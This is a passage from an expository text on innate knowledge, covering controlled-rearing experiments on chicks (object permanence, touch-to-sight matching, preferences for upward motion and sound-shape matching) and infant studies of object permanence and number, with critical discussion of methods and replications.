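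So the bees inherit the dance and learn to do it accurately. It would be strange to conclude that they understand only the part they learn. A bee that has followed older dancers gives better directions, but nothing in the experiment suggests that she has a better idea of what directions are for. The learning may only calibrate the dance. Bees judge distance by how much scenery passes their eyes, which depends on the landscape, so it may help young bees to copy the local standard rather than inherit a fixed one. Whether a dancing bee has in mind the place she is signalling is a separate question, and answering it would require studying how bees use what they know about places.

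New Caledonian crows use twigs to get insects out of holes and cut tools from the stiff leaves of pandanus trees. The tools differ from region to region, so people had suspected that young crows learn to make them from their elders. Ben Kenward and colleagues raised four chicks by hand, without any contact with adults of their species, for *Tool manufacture by naive juvenile crows* (2005). Two watched their human keepers fetch food with twigs and two saw no demonstrations, but all four began to use twigs to get food out of crevices. One of the crows that saw no demonstrations also cut a tool from a pandanus leaf.

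This looks much more intelligent than egg-rolling, because using a tool means fitting one object to another. The experimenters kept the crows from learning from others, but the crows could still learn from their own successes and failures. In a longer report on the same birds the next year, Kenward's team described how the young crows, before they had used a tool successfully, held twigs and other objects in their bills and rubbed or poked them against surfaces, though there was no food to get. They seem to inherit an inclination to poke things with sticks, and to learn to use the sticks as tools when poking gets them food. If so, a crow could become a skilled tool user the way a Skinnerian creature becomes skilled at anything, by repeating what worked. It might also come to understand why a long twig reaches food that a short one does not, but the hand-rearing experiment could not show whether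 any crow did.

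## What do newborn animals know before they have seen anything?

Even Kenward's hand-reared crows had chances to learn by practice. To find out what an animal knows without learning, an experimenter has to control everything it experiences and test it before it has had much time to learn. Nobody can do this with human babies, who also can do little in their first months that would show what they know. Most of this research has therefore used domestic chicks.

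### Why researchers use chicks

Chicks hatch able to see, walk and feed themselves. An experimenter can incubate the eggs in complete darkness and wear night-vision goggles to move the hatchlings, so that the first thing a chick sees is part of the experiment. This would not work with many mammals. In rodents, for example, the visual cortex does not mature normally in the dark (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015, *Origins of Knowledge*).

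In their first few days, chicks become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see, normally their mother, and try to stay close to it. Biologists call this imprinting, and it also works with objects that look nothing like a hen. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that fifteen minutes with a rotating, lit-up red box or blue cylinder gives a chick a preference for that object that lasts at least two days. Animals can also imprint on something more abstract than an object's appearance. Ducklings that had imprinted on two objects of the same shape later preferred a new pair with matching shapes to a new pair with different shapes.

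Researchers use a chick's attachment to the object it imprinted on to test what the chick recognises and expects. If it recognises the object from an unfamiliar angle, it will stand next to it, and if it expects the object to be behind the left-hand screen, it will wait there.

Imprinting is a kind of learning, but it works together with an unlearned preference. Newly hatched chicks readily approach a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, and seem to be attracted by its head and neck. They will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. Chicks that have sat quietly in a dark incubator don't show the preference until some mild disturbance brings it out, such as being picked up and put in a running wheel. The preference is still innate by the working definition above, because a chick learns nothing about what hens look like from being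 picked up. McCabe describes a theory in which the preference directs the chick towards something alive, and the chick then learns through imprinting what that particular animal looks like.

In controlled rearing, the experimenter decides what the animal experiences from birth or hatching. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood, of Indiana University, do this with automated chambers about the size of a large suitcase. Each chick lives alone in a white plastic box with a computer monitor at either end. The floor is wire mesh, and the food is grain because a heap of grain, unlike a solid object, does not keep a fixed shape. The only solid thing the chick can see, apart from its own body, is the virtual object on one of the monitors. Cameras in the ceiling track the chick day and night. A computer shows the displays and scores the behaviour, which prevents the experimenters' hopes from influencing the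 result and lets each chick complete hundreds of trials.

Chicks incubated in the dark can show what develops without light, but they may not be typical, because eggs under a hen get some light whenever she leaves the nest. For *Prenatal light exposure affects number sense and the mental number line* (2025), researchers lit half of their eggs for the last three days before hatching and kept the rest in the dark. They then trained the chicks to peck at the fourth of ten identical bottle-cap-like objects in a row. The light changed how the chicks dealt with number and with the left-to-right order of the row.

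### Objects that go out of sight

People expect an object that goes behind a screen to continue to exist, an expectation psychologists call object permanence. Experiments in the 1990s showed that five-day-old chicks would search for a hidden imprinting object behind the correct one of two screens. But those chicks had been trained to search, and it was unclear whether enough contrary experience could have taught them otherwise. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) addressed both issues in two experiments with eight chicks each.

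In the first experiment, each chick spent four days with a red three-lobed object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room. Nothing ever passed in front of the object, so the chick never saw one thing hide another. Testing began on the fifth day. When the chick walked up to its object, two screens rose from the virtual floor, one on each side. In the easier trials, the object moved behind one of the screens and stayed there for two minutes. In the harder trials, a screen slid to the middle of the room, covered the object and carried it back to the side. The chick never saw the object move to the side, so it had to work out the object's position from the movement of the screen.

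The chicks completed about 1,350 trials each on average, and they spent more time beside the correct screen in both kinds of trial. In the first minute, all eight did so reliably when the object moved, and seven did when the screen moved. Their preference weakened during the second minute. Over the full two minutes, the average preference for the correct screen was 2.3 times the standard deviation between chicks in the easier trials and 1.45 times in the harder ones. Both are large effects by the standards of psychology.

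The second experiment tested whether the chicks' expectation would hold despite contrary experience. Four chicks grew up in a natural world, where the object went behind one of two screens and was still there when the screens dropped up to twenty seconds later. Four others grew up in an unnatural world, where the object went behind one screen but was always behind the other when the screens dropped. The two worlds were equally predictable. Each chick in the unnatural world saw thousands of these impossible events over four days and no normal ones. If chicks simply learn where hidden objects turn up, these chicks should have learned to wait by the screen the object had not gone behind.

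The screens stayed up during the tests, so the chicks got no further information about where the object was. All eight spent more of the first minute by the screen the object had gone behind. The average preference was 2.3 standard deviations in the natural group and 2.0 in the unnatural group, even though half of the trials used screens of a new colour.

The experiment had only four chicks in each group, so it could detect only a very large difference between the two worlds. About 1,660 trials per chick make it nearly certain that each bird preferred the natural screen, but they don't rule out some effect of the unnatural world. The chicks also had no strong reason to act on the pattern, even if they noticed it, because during rearing the object came back within half a minute wherever they stood.

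Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. The first experiment is good evidence that chicks do not learn it by watching things disappear and reappear. But it does not show that the ability develops before hatching, because every chick had spent four days watching an object move smoothly before its first test. That experience matters, because Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, found that chicks raised with objects that moved in visible jumps did not develop object permanence. Wood and colleagues note this themselves, saying that visible violations disrupt the expectation but hidden ones do not.

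Two explanations fit these results. The expectation may be complete at hatching and then damaged by seeing objects jump. Or chicks may hatch with a strong readiness to treat things as continuous, but need to see some ordinary movement before the expectation forms. Deciding between these would require testing chicks on hidden objects in their first minutes of sight, before they have seen anything move for long. That is hard because the test only works if the chick is already attached to the object.

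Wood and colleagues suggest that retinal waves may train the brain to have this expectation before hatching, since each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path. They also suggest that a critical period may then close, after which experience can no longer change the expectation. The experiments did not test either idea.

### From touch to sight

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux asked whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which by looking if he suddenly gained sight. The empiricist philosopher John Locke thought he would not, because he would first have to learn from experience how the feel of a shape goes with its look.

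Since the eighteenth century, surgeons have been able to test whether people who gain their sight after years of blindness can recognize by sight the shapes they know by touch, but the results are hard to interpret. These patients often see poorly, so one who fails may be unable to make out the shapes at all. A patient who succeeds may have relied on what other people had told him about how things look. Human newborns can match the shape of a dummy they have sucked to one they see, but they have usually had some chance to see and touch things together.

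In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in the dark in small compartments, each containing two wooden cubes five centimetres across. Some chicks had smooth cubes, and the others had cubes that each had twelve metal bolts sticking out of the sides. The chicks stayed there for at least 24 hours. Infrared films of other chicks in the same conditions showed that they were in contact with a cube more than half the time. Each chick then saw for the first time, in a lit arena where a smooth cube turned slowly in one corner and a bumpy one in another. Mesh kept the chick from touching either cube.

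The researchers tested 103 chicks, and 72 of them approached one of the cubes within six minutes. Chicks that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61 per cent of their choosing time near the smooth one, compared with 45 per cent for chicks that had lived with bumpy cubes. The difference was already there in the first minute. Since the chicks differed only in what they had touched, they must have connected the feel of the cubes with their look, without ever having felt and seen anything at the same time.

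The effect is real but modest. The bumpy group's choices were not clearly different from an even split, so the result depends on the comparison between the two groups. The task was easier than Molyneux's in that the chicks only had to tell rough from smooth, which might need only a link between an uneven feel and an uneven look, whereas Molyneux's man has to recognise a particular solid shape. It was harder in that each chick knew only one of the objects by touch, while the man would know both. Locke's claim was about people, and a chick's brain is much more mature at hatching than a baby's is at birth. But his reason was a general one, that touch and sight have nothing in common until experience connects them, and chicks are a counterexample to that.

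The chicks had learned what their cube felt like, since chicks raised with bolts had different preferences from chicks raised without them. But they had not learned how touch corresponds to sight. Their ability to recognise the cube on sight was therefore partly innate and partly learned, much like the rat's aversion to a flavour that once made it ill.

### What draws a chick's attention

Versace and Vallortigara divide early knowledge into expectations about how the world works, such as object permanence, and preferences that lead the animal to approach or avoid things. Newborn chicks have many such preferences. They approach patterns arranged like a face, lights that move like the joints of a walking animal, and objects that start moving by themselves, all of which are signs that something may be alive.

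Moving upwards is another sign of life, because few lifeless things climb by themselves. Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023), in *A spontaneous gravity prior*, put chicks that had hatched in the dark between two monitors, with a red disc moving up on one and down on the other. When the discs accelerated at the rate of a falling object, the 55 chicks spent a median of 60.5 per cent of their time near the rising one. When the discs moved at a constant speed, another 51 chicks spent 63.2 per cent. A third group showed no preference between two rising discs, one accelerating and one moving at a constant speed. In the last experiment, 31 chicks strongly preferred a falling disc to a blank screen, so the preference for rising discs does not come from a fear of falling ones.

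The researchers call this a "gravity prior", which is too strong a name. A chick that expected objects to obey gravity might be expected to respond to how a disc accelerates, and these chicks did not. An attraction to upward movement is enough to explain their behaviour. It presumably evolved because living things move upwards more than lifeless ones do, which is another of Dennett's free-floating rationales.

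In *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2026) recorded from 213 neurons in a part of the chick forebrain that combines information from several senses, while the chicks watched discs move up or down for half a second. Forty responded differently to the two directions, and 31 of those responded more to upward movement. The chicks raised their heads when a disc rose, even if its colour meant no food would follow. The activity of the forty neurons predicted these head movements better than the activity of randomly chosen neurons did.

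The recordings came from only two chicks, aged eight to eleven days, which had lived with the lights on for fourteen hours a day. They had trained with stationary discs but could have learned about movement in their cages. The evidence that the preference is unlearned therefore still comes from the behaviour of Bliss's newly hatched birds, and the neurons are a plausible mechanism for that preference. In pigeons, owls and crows, neurons in comparable visual areas tend to favour downward movement. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that chickens may differ because they live mostly on the ground.

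Speakers of many languages match the nonsense word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. Psychologists have proposed that people learn this from the shapes of letters, the shape of the mouth or language in general. Loconsole, Benavides-Varela and Regolin (2026) tested the two words on chicks in *Matching sounds to shapes*.

In the first experiment, researchers trained 42 three-day-old chicks to walk round a panel showing a shape that was part round and part spiky. The chicks then chose between a round and a spiky panel, without reward, while a loudspeaker repeated either "bouba" or "kiki". They chose the round panel 66 per cent of the time with "bouba" and 44 per cent with "kiki". A separate group that heard silence or classical music chose it 58 per cent of the time, so "kiki" reversed a mild preference for round shapes. The second experiment tested 40 untrained chicks on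 their first day after hatching. With "bouba", 80 per cent went to the round shape first, compared with only 25 per cent with "kiki".

Chickens cannot say "bouba" or "kiki", so the shape of a speaker's mouth cannot explain why the chicks matched these sounds to shapes. Natural selection may have built in the connection, because round things tend to make lower and more continuous sounds than spiky ones when they roll or hit the ground. Alternatively, the chicks may be matching by level of arousal, with "kiki" being a more exciting sound and a spiky shape a more exciting sight. That would still be an unlearned link between two senses, but it would not involve any idea of how objects sound.

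Oddly, chimpanzees, gorillas and a bonobo called Kanzi all failed tests of the same effect. Kanzi had spent years learning to match words with pictures. Jared Taglialatela, who worked on that study, told Scientific American that Kanzi may have tried to guess what the new words meant (*‘Mind-blowing’ baby chick study challenges a theory of how humans evolved language*). This doesn't explain why the other apes failed.

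Most of these results come from testing each chick once, for a few minutes, and that method has produced misleading results before. An earlier team reported that newborn chicks notice which shapes tend to follow which in a sequence, because the birds preferred a sequence in an unfamiliar order. Wood, Johnson and Wood (2019), in *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability*, repeated the test in their chambers with more than 250 times as much data per chick. None of the chicks showed the ability, although they did recognise the individual shapes. The preference for upward movement and the matching of sounds to shapes have each appeared in two separate groups of chicks, so they are better supported than the touch experiment, which tested recognition in one group.

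### What chicks cannot do without the right experience

Chicks are also very good at recognising objects. After a week with a single virtual object that turns through a limited range of angles, a chick can recognise it from angles it has never seen. This ability develops quickly, but it is not purely innate, because it depends on what the chick sees in that first week.

Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, raised chicks with a line drawing of an object. The drawing moved as the object would and had its outlines and edges, but no colour, texture or shading between them. They compared these chicks with chicks from earlier experiments that had been raised with the full object. In the first experiment, all eleven chicks raised with full objects recognised theirs from new angles. Only four of the twelve raised with drawings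 did better than chance, and those four did much worse than the chicks raised with full objects. In the second, the object turned through a full circle, which gave the chicks six times as many views. All ten chicks raised with full objects succeeded, but only one of the ten raised with drawings did, although they had seen their drawings for more than a hundred hours.

The chicks were less attracted to the drawings than to the full objects, which could have caused the difference, since a weakly attached chick has less reason to seek out its object. So in a third experiment, Wood and Wood used flat red shapes, either filled in or outlined in red. The chicks became equally attached to both kinds, but eight of twelve recognised the filled-in shapes, compared with one of ten for the outlines.

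The chicks raised with drawings may have shown no preference because they treated the test objects as the same kind of thing, even if they saw that the objects differed. They also had only one or a few drawings to look at, and a wider variety might have been enough. Still, pigeons that have grown up among real things recognise line drawings without difficulty, so reading a drawing probably depends on earlier experience of solid surfaces. Wood and Wood suggest that the brain's edge detectors need exposure to natural surfaces before they can pick out lines efficiently.

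Other experiments show that the object also has to move slowly and smoothly. Chicks raised with fast-moving objects form a distorted picture of them. Chicks therefore learn to recognise objects from the kind they normally meet, rather than being able from the start to recognise objects in any form. Speed of learning is also a poor guide to how much is innate, as Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) found in *Computational origins of shape perception*, when general-purpose neural networks learned to sort objects by shape from simulated views of a chick's chamber.

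### Does a chick understand that hidden things persist?

Of these abilities, object permanence looks most like understanding, because an expectation about hidden objects seems to be something that can be true or false, whereas a preference for rising discs guides where a chick goes. For the chicks raised in the unnatural world, the expectation was false.

The blog post *Woods new preprint on object permanence* (2024) accepts the results but doubts that they involve knowledge or learning. Vertebrates have a midbrain structure, called the optic tectum in birds, that maps the visual field and turns the animal towards whatever matters in it. If each place on the map holds a running estimate of whether something worth approaching is there, and the estimates shift with any movement the eye detects, then when an object slides behind a screen, the estimate would move with it and stay there for a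 while, and the chick would go to that place. Evolution would have built this routine for a world in which objects do not teleport, and because the routine does not learn, it would not change however many times the chick saw them do so.

The author's hunch could explain the harder trials, in which the screen's movement would carry the estimate along with it, and perhaps why the preference fades over two minutes. It fits Prasad's chicks less well, because a fixed routine should not depend on whether a chick grew up with objects that moved smoothly or jumped, unless the routine needs some experience to set it up.

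Whichever explanation is right, the chicks seem to have some of the abilities that make up understanding. They predict where the object is, at least in the sense that they go there. They handle some changes, such as a moving screen or one of a new colour. Some evidence suggests that chicks also notice when a prediction fails. *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects* reports that chicks react when an object turns up where they had reason to think there was nothing. They look at it more with the left eye, as birds tend to do with something new, although this depends on the chick's sex. The experiments ruled out the explanation that the chicks were only noticing that the scene looked different. These chicks were eight days old, so they had had some time to learn.

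The chicks in the unnatural world did not learn from the failures. A child watching a conjuror who always puts a ball under the left cup and produces it from the right one would soon start looking under the right cup. She could still believe that balls stay where people put them, because she could suppose that there is a trick. The chicks persisted in their search, just as the goose keeps pulling when the egg has gone. However, they were only a few days old, and a child of that age could not have searched at all.

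A reader of the blog post suggested a test in which the chick's own object goes behind the first screen, and then a different object comes out from there and moves behind the second. A chick that only follows movement should be drawn to the second screen, while one that keeps track of its own object should stay at the first. The reader expected the chick to follow the second object.

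## What do human infants know from the start?

A chick shows where it expects a hidden object to be by walking there. Young babies cannot walk, and until about nine months they do not even search for hidden things within reach. If an attractive toy disappears under a cloth, they do not try to lift the cloth, although they can easily grasp it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget took this as a sign that young babies do not know that hidden things still exist. For such a baby, he wrote, an object that goes out of sight is "a mere image which reenters the void".

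Piaget knew that younger babies sometimes behave as if they understand that an object still exists when they cannot see it. A baby who loses sight of a moving object looks for it further along its path, and one who drops something she was holding stretches out her arm to get it back. Piaget thought she was only continuing what she had been doing, as though the movement itself would bring the object back. When it did not, she tried nothing else.

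But getting a toy from under a cloth takes two actions, the first done to make the second possible, and Piaget's own observations suggested that babies begin to combine actions in this way only at about nine months. A younger baby might know where the toy is but be unable to organise a search. The psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried simpler tests and found that five-month-olds reach for an object after the lights go out. Piaget could have answered that they were finishing a reach they had begun in the light.

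### The screen and the box

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that only requires a baby to look. She sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to its floor. The screen swung away from her until it lay flat, then back towards her. The experimenters repeated this until she looked for no more than half as long as she had at first, which took about seven trials on average. Psychologists call this loss of interest habituation.

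The experimenters then stood a yellow box with red stars on it behind the screen, in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it touched the box and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rose and hid the box but swung all the way to the floor, through the space where the box was. When the screen came back, the box was still standing there. The trick used a one-way mirror and a second stage, identical but with no box. When the screen reached the box, the experimenters switched the lights from one stage to the other. They had also switched the lights during habituation so that the babies would be used to the flicker.

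The babies' preference for novelty works against the result the experimenters predicted. They had grown bored with the full swing. If the box no longer existed for them once they couldn't see it, the impossible event would repeat that swing, and the shorter swing would be new. They should look longer at the full swing only if they expected the box to be in the way.

The experimenters showed each event up to three times to 21 infants, who were on average five months and twelve days old. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, whichever event they saw first. If infants had no real preference, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in ten thousand. The observers who timed the looks could not see the stage. Another 22 infants saw the same two swings with the box to one side, where it could not block the screen. They showed no overall preference, so the first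 group probably did not look longer just because they liked the bigger movement.

To expect the screen to stop, a baby has to assume that the box is still there and that one solid object cannot pass through another. She also has to remember the box for about three seconds, from when it disappears until the screen should hit it. Baillargeon and her co-authors concluded that five-month-olds know both facts, and that they probably fail Piaget's test because they cannot yet plan the search.

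Psychologists now call this the violation-of-expectation method. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) describe the general procedure in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*. Infants see one event that fits the expectation being tested and one that violates it. If the controls are adequate and infants reliably look longer at the event that violates the expectation, the researchers conclude that they have it.

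### Surprise or familiarity

Babies who have seen something many times usually look longer at something new, but those who have not finished taking in an event often prefer to keep looking at it. In the screen experiment, the full swing was the familiar event, so the babies may have looked longer at it for that reason, without noticing anything impossible.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested whether infants are surprised when a swinging screen seems to pass through a block. Each of the 36 infants first habituated to a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to go through a block. All of them then saw all three events, plus a short swing with no block. If passing through a block is surprising in itself, even infants habituated to a different event should have looked at that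 one for a long time. The researchers found instead that looking times followed how new or familiar each event was to the infant.

A preference for the familiar does not easily explain the results of the 1985 control group. Those babies had also habituated to the full swing, in almost exactly the same number of trials, so familiarity should have drawn them to it as well. There was some sign of this, since the babies who saw the full swing first did look longer at it initially. Before the test, however, the experimenters showed the main group the box for two periods of three seconds, while the control babies could look for as long as they liked and took about nine seconds each time. A baby who has barely had time to take in the box may be more inclined to look at the part of the scene she knows.

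The screen experiment therefore gives the claim some support but is not enough to establish it. It is more persuasive alongside tests that do not depend on how long a baby looks. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, reports that studies of what infants reach for agree with studies of what they look at. The chicks that chose the right screen did so by walking to it, though chicks provide only indirect evidence about babies.

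### Six systems

Spelke has built a general theory on results like these. She thinks humans are born with at least six systems of core knowledge, which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each deals with properties shared by everything in its domain. The object system represents things as solid and as moving along unbroken paths, whether they are cars or grapes. The agent system represents agents, whether hens or people, as causing things to happen and pursuing goals efficiently. The social system can represent a ball with a cartoon face as someone to share experiences with. Since these properties are the same everywhere, the systems help children learn wherever they grow up.

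Spelke places these systems between perception and belief. Like vision, they work from birth and throughout life, automatically and unconsciously, whenever we attend to something of the right kind. Like beliefs, they concern things we cannot perceive directly, such as the solidity of an object we have not touched or the intentions of someone we are watching. She also thinks they evolved long ago, because animals as distant from us as fish seem to have some of them. In her view, animals are more likely to share our most important abstract concepts than our particular sensory experiences, though people commonly suppose that a guppy or a newborn mouse has sensations but no abstract ideas.

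Her model for studying innate abilities is the psychologist Eleanor Gibson's work on the "visual cliff". Gibson put animals on a platform with a sheet of glass running out on either side. One side had a surface just below the glass, and the other had a surface far below it. Rats that had grown up in the dark avoided the apparent drop the first time they were in the light. Cats reared in the dark at first walked out on both sides, but began to avoid the deep one as their eyesight improved over the next few days, even though all their experience on the glass suggested it was safe. They resemble the chicks that kept expecting hidden objects to stay put after thousands of demonstrations to the contrary.

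Core knowledge should go beyond perception, such as seeing depth. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants who had seen a stationary rod found the two equally interesting, so they had apparently not worked out what was behind the block. But infants who had seen the visible ends move back and forth together had perceived a single rod.

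In a further experiment, infants sat in a moving chair. When the rod moved in step with the chair, its image stayed in the same part of their view, yet they still perceived one connected rod. When only the chair moved, the image shifted across their view, and they did not perceive a connected rod. Infants therefore group surfaces by how those surfaces move in the room, a more abstract property than an image's movement across the eye.

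The object system also seems not to use much of the information that adults would. Fei Xu and Susan Carey let infants see two familiar objects, different in shape, colour and texture, come out in turn from behind a single screen. An adult would conclude that there were at least two objects behind it. When the researchers took the screen away, the infants were as surprised by two objects as by one. They seem to track a moving object without using its appearance to tell it from another. If chicks are the same, the blog reader was right to expect them to follow the second object.

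Five-month-olds have had five months to learn that solid objects block each other. Baillargeon (1987) later gave the screen test to younger infants in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, but even they had more than three months of experience. These experiments can show that an ability appears before infants search for hidden objects, but they cannot show that it is innate. To test that, researchers have had to study newborns in maternity wards.

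Newborns see a partly hidden moving rod as complete only if it moves in rapid jumps, like the light in a row of bulbs that flash one after another. Spelke takes this as a sign that the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum, is responsible. Some of the evidence for an innate object system in humans therefore points to the same part of the brain that the sceptical blog post used to explain the chicks' behaviour without attributing knowledge to them.

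### Number in the first days

The best-known evidence from newborns is about number. Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, tested babies aged between seven and a hundred hours in a Paris hospital. Each baby sat in front of a black screen for two minutes and listened to strings of repeated syllables. Some babies heard only strings of four syllables, and others heard only strings of twelve. Then, as the sounds continued, each baby saw four pictures of coloured shapes with eyes and mouths. In two of the pictures, the number of shapes matched the number of syllables in a string, and in the other two it didn't.

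When the numbers were four and twelve, 15 of 16 newborns looked longer at the pictures that matched the number of sounds they heard. With six and eighteen, 15 of another 16 did, but with four and eight only 11 of 16 did, which is not clearly better than chance. Newborns seem to need a ratio of about three to one to tell two numbers apart. Infants can do it with a ratio of two to one by six months, and three to two by nine months. Adults and many animals also depend on the ratio when they judge number without counting, which makes it more likely that the newborns were using an early form of the same ability.

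The researchers excluded 50 babies, more than they kept, mostly because the babies fussed or fell asleep. This is not surprising, since newborns are rarely alert for long, but 16 babies per experiment is a small sample.

The babies also looked longer at the match, whereas infants in the screen experiment looked longer at the event that should not have happened. This does not undermine the number result, which only requires that babies tell a match from a mismatch, and almost all of them looked longer at the match. In the screen experiment, it matters which event infants look at longer, because researchers infer surprise from longer looking. If babies sometimes look longer at what fits, a long look alone does not show that something seemed wrong to them.

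It is harder to be sure that the babies were matching number. The researchers gave strings with many syllables and strings with few the same total duration, so a baby could not match a longer sound with a bigger picture. This meant that the syllables in the longer strings were shorter and came faster. The shapes in the pictures were of similar size however many there were, so more shapes covered more of the screen. A baby could therefore pass by pairing faster syllables with more colour, without representing number at all. That would be an odd pairing, but there is some evidence that newborns connect number with length and duration, and a general sense of more and less might be enough to lead a baby to make it.

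Older infants do worse than newborns at matching the number of things they see to the number of sounds they hear. Early experiments suggested that infants look longer at a set of objects that matches the number of sounds, but later ones found no preference or the opposite preference. Infants do succeed with two or three things that naturally go together, such as voices and faces. Izard and colleagues suggest that older infants pay too much attention to how particular things look and sound, while a newborn's eyesight and hearing are so crude that number stands out. That may be right, but because the ability is easier to demonstrate at two days than at six months, the claim that newborns have it needs some independent support.

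*Neural evidence for an abstract sense of number in humans at birth*, a 2026 preprint, describes scalp recordings of electrical brain activity in 21 babies in their first three days of life. The babies heard syllables in groups of four or twelve and saw either four or twelve dots (Thomson, 2026, *Babies are born with the neural foundations for maths*). The pictures pulsed at a steady rate, so the researchers could pick out brain activity with the same rhythm. This activity was significantly weaker when the number of dots matched the number of syllables.

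The researchers attribute the drop to repetition suppression, the brain's tendency to respond less to something it has just met. On this reading, the newborn brain treats four dots after four syllables as a repetition. The team had offered a different account the year before in *Neural Dynamics of Cross-Modal Numerosity Integration in Human Newborns* (Buiatti, Eccher and colleagues, 2025). They reported that when the numbers matched, the response to the pictures fell in central regions while the response to the sounds grew, and concluded that the babies were processing sights and sounds together. Both accounts require the brain to register the match, so the main finding does not depend on which is right. But the experiment used four and twelve again, so a general sense of more and less could still explain the finding. Izard also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication.

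*Newborn infants show neural sensitivity to changes in auditorily presented numerical information* reports a larger study, of hearing alone. Researchers repeatedly played a two-part sound to 104 sleeping newborns and occasionally replaced it with a sound of one part or three. The babies' brains responded differently to the replacements. This fits Spelke's description of core knowledge as automatic and unconscious rather well. But it also shows how little a brain response to number may involve, since nobody would say that a sleeping baby understood that there had been three sounds.

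Newborns have had some experience too, because they can hear in the womb. They could have become used to groups of sounds there, as Gottlieb's ducklings became used to their own calls in the egg. They could hardly have learned there to match a number of shapes to a number of sounds, so experience in the womb is a less likely explanation for the matching experiments than for the one on sleeping babies. Even so, Versace and Vallortigara think researchers can hardly establish whether such abilities are learned in humans.

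Moore and Lewkowicz were not the only ones to press Spelke about development. One of the twenty-five commentaries published with her response is titled "The key to understanding core knowledge resides in the fetus". Spelke does not deny that the fetal period matters, and she points to experiments on unborn mice, whose retinas produce patterns of activity like those an animal sees when it walks forward. These patterns might build or sharpen an ability to see depth before the mouse opens its eyes. Such an ability would still be innate, like the wiring that retinal waves refine.

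### Cats, trees and shopping carts at two months

Scans of slightly older babies have produced striking results, though these are weaker evidence of what is innate. Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging to record the brain activity of 130 awake two-month-olds. According to Science 2.0's *At 2 Months, Babies Can Categorize Objects* (2026), the babies lay on a beanbag in sound-cancelling headphones and watched bright pictures for 15 to 20 minutes. The pictures came from twelve categories, including cats, birds, trees, rubber ducks and shopping carts.

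The researchers could predict which category of object a baby was looking at from the activity in her visual areas. The patterns resembled those of adults, even in separating living things from lifeless ones and large things from small. Scimex's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* reports that 65 of the babies were scanned again at nine months, and The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* reports that the resemblance to adults was stronger by then.

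These babies had about eight weeks of visual experience, and a chick needs only one week with an object to recognise it from new angles. Nature Asia (2026) acknowledges that the results leave open how much of this organisation comes from experience and how much is there at birth. Few two-month-olds can have seen many shopping carts, but a brain that responds to features such as wires and corners, which carts have and cats do not, will produce different patterns for the two without having learned anything about either.

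In the San Mateo Daily Journal's *2-month-olds see the world in a more complex way than scientists thought*, O'Doherty says that people might not expect a baby of this age to understand so much about what she sees. The scans alone can't show understanding, because a baby whose brain separates cats from trees may not expect cats to move and trees to stay where they are.

### Helpers and hinderers

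Research on what infants know about other people has had a more public setback. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden character with eyes. It tried to climb a hill and failed, then one character pushed it up from below and another pushed it down from above. When the experimenters offered the infants the two pushers, nearly all reached for the helper. Many people concluded that babies judge others by how they treat third parties, long before anyone teaches them to.

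ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that test infants using a single procedure and combine their data, which gives them a far larger sample than any one laboratory could manage. They repeated the hill experiment for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, and the results were evidence against a preference for helpers. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies had suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

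This leaves most of Spelke's theory intact. Reaching for a toy shows which one an infant likes, and she could understand what the helper is trying to do without liking it more. Another of the commentaries on Spelke's book still defends "core social goal understanding (and, perhaps, core morality)" in infants who cannot yet speak. But the infants in 2007 were almost unanimous, as Izard's newborns were, and that did not guarantee a reliable result. The screen experiment and the newborn number experiments deserve some of the same caution, since they also rest on a couple of dozen babies or fewer per group.

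### Concepts or perception

Spelke says that core knowledge contains concepts. She considers them abstract because they support inferences about things nobody can perceive directly, such as whether an object behind a screen is solid. She assigns the explicit concepts we use in talking and deliberate thinking to other systems.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist known for her account of how children learn to count, largely agrees. *Ten-Month-Old Infants’ Reaching Choices for “more”* lists her among the researchers who regard infants' representations of number as conceptual, and contrasts this group with those who explain the same abilities by perceptual cues. For example, a picture of eight dots usually has more outline than a picture of four, and infants may be responding to that difference. The experiments that match pictures with sounds partly answer this objection, because syllables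 have no outline.

Carey separates what a representation is about from the form it takes. When infants follow an object, they represent something that lasts and that other solid things cannot pass through. No combination of colours and edges amounts to that, so she calls the representation a concept. But she thinks its form is closer to a picture than to a sentence. The number sense could work like a thermometer, with a signal that grows with the number of things as mercury rises with temperature. We can compare two levels of mercury, but no level can express the thought that there are not twelve things in the room. Philosophers who define a concept as a building block of such thoughts would say that the infant does not have one yet.

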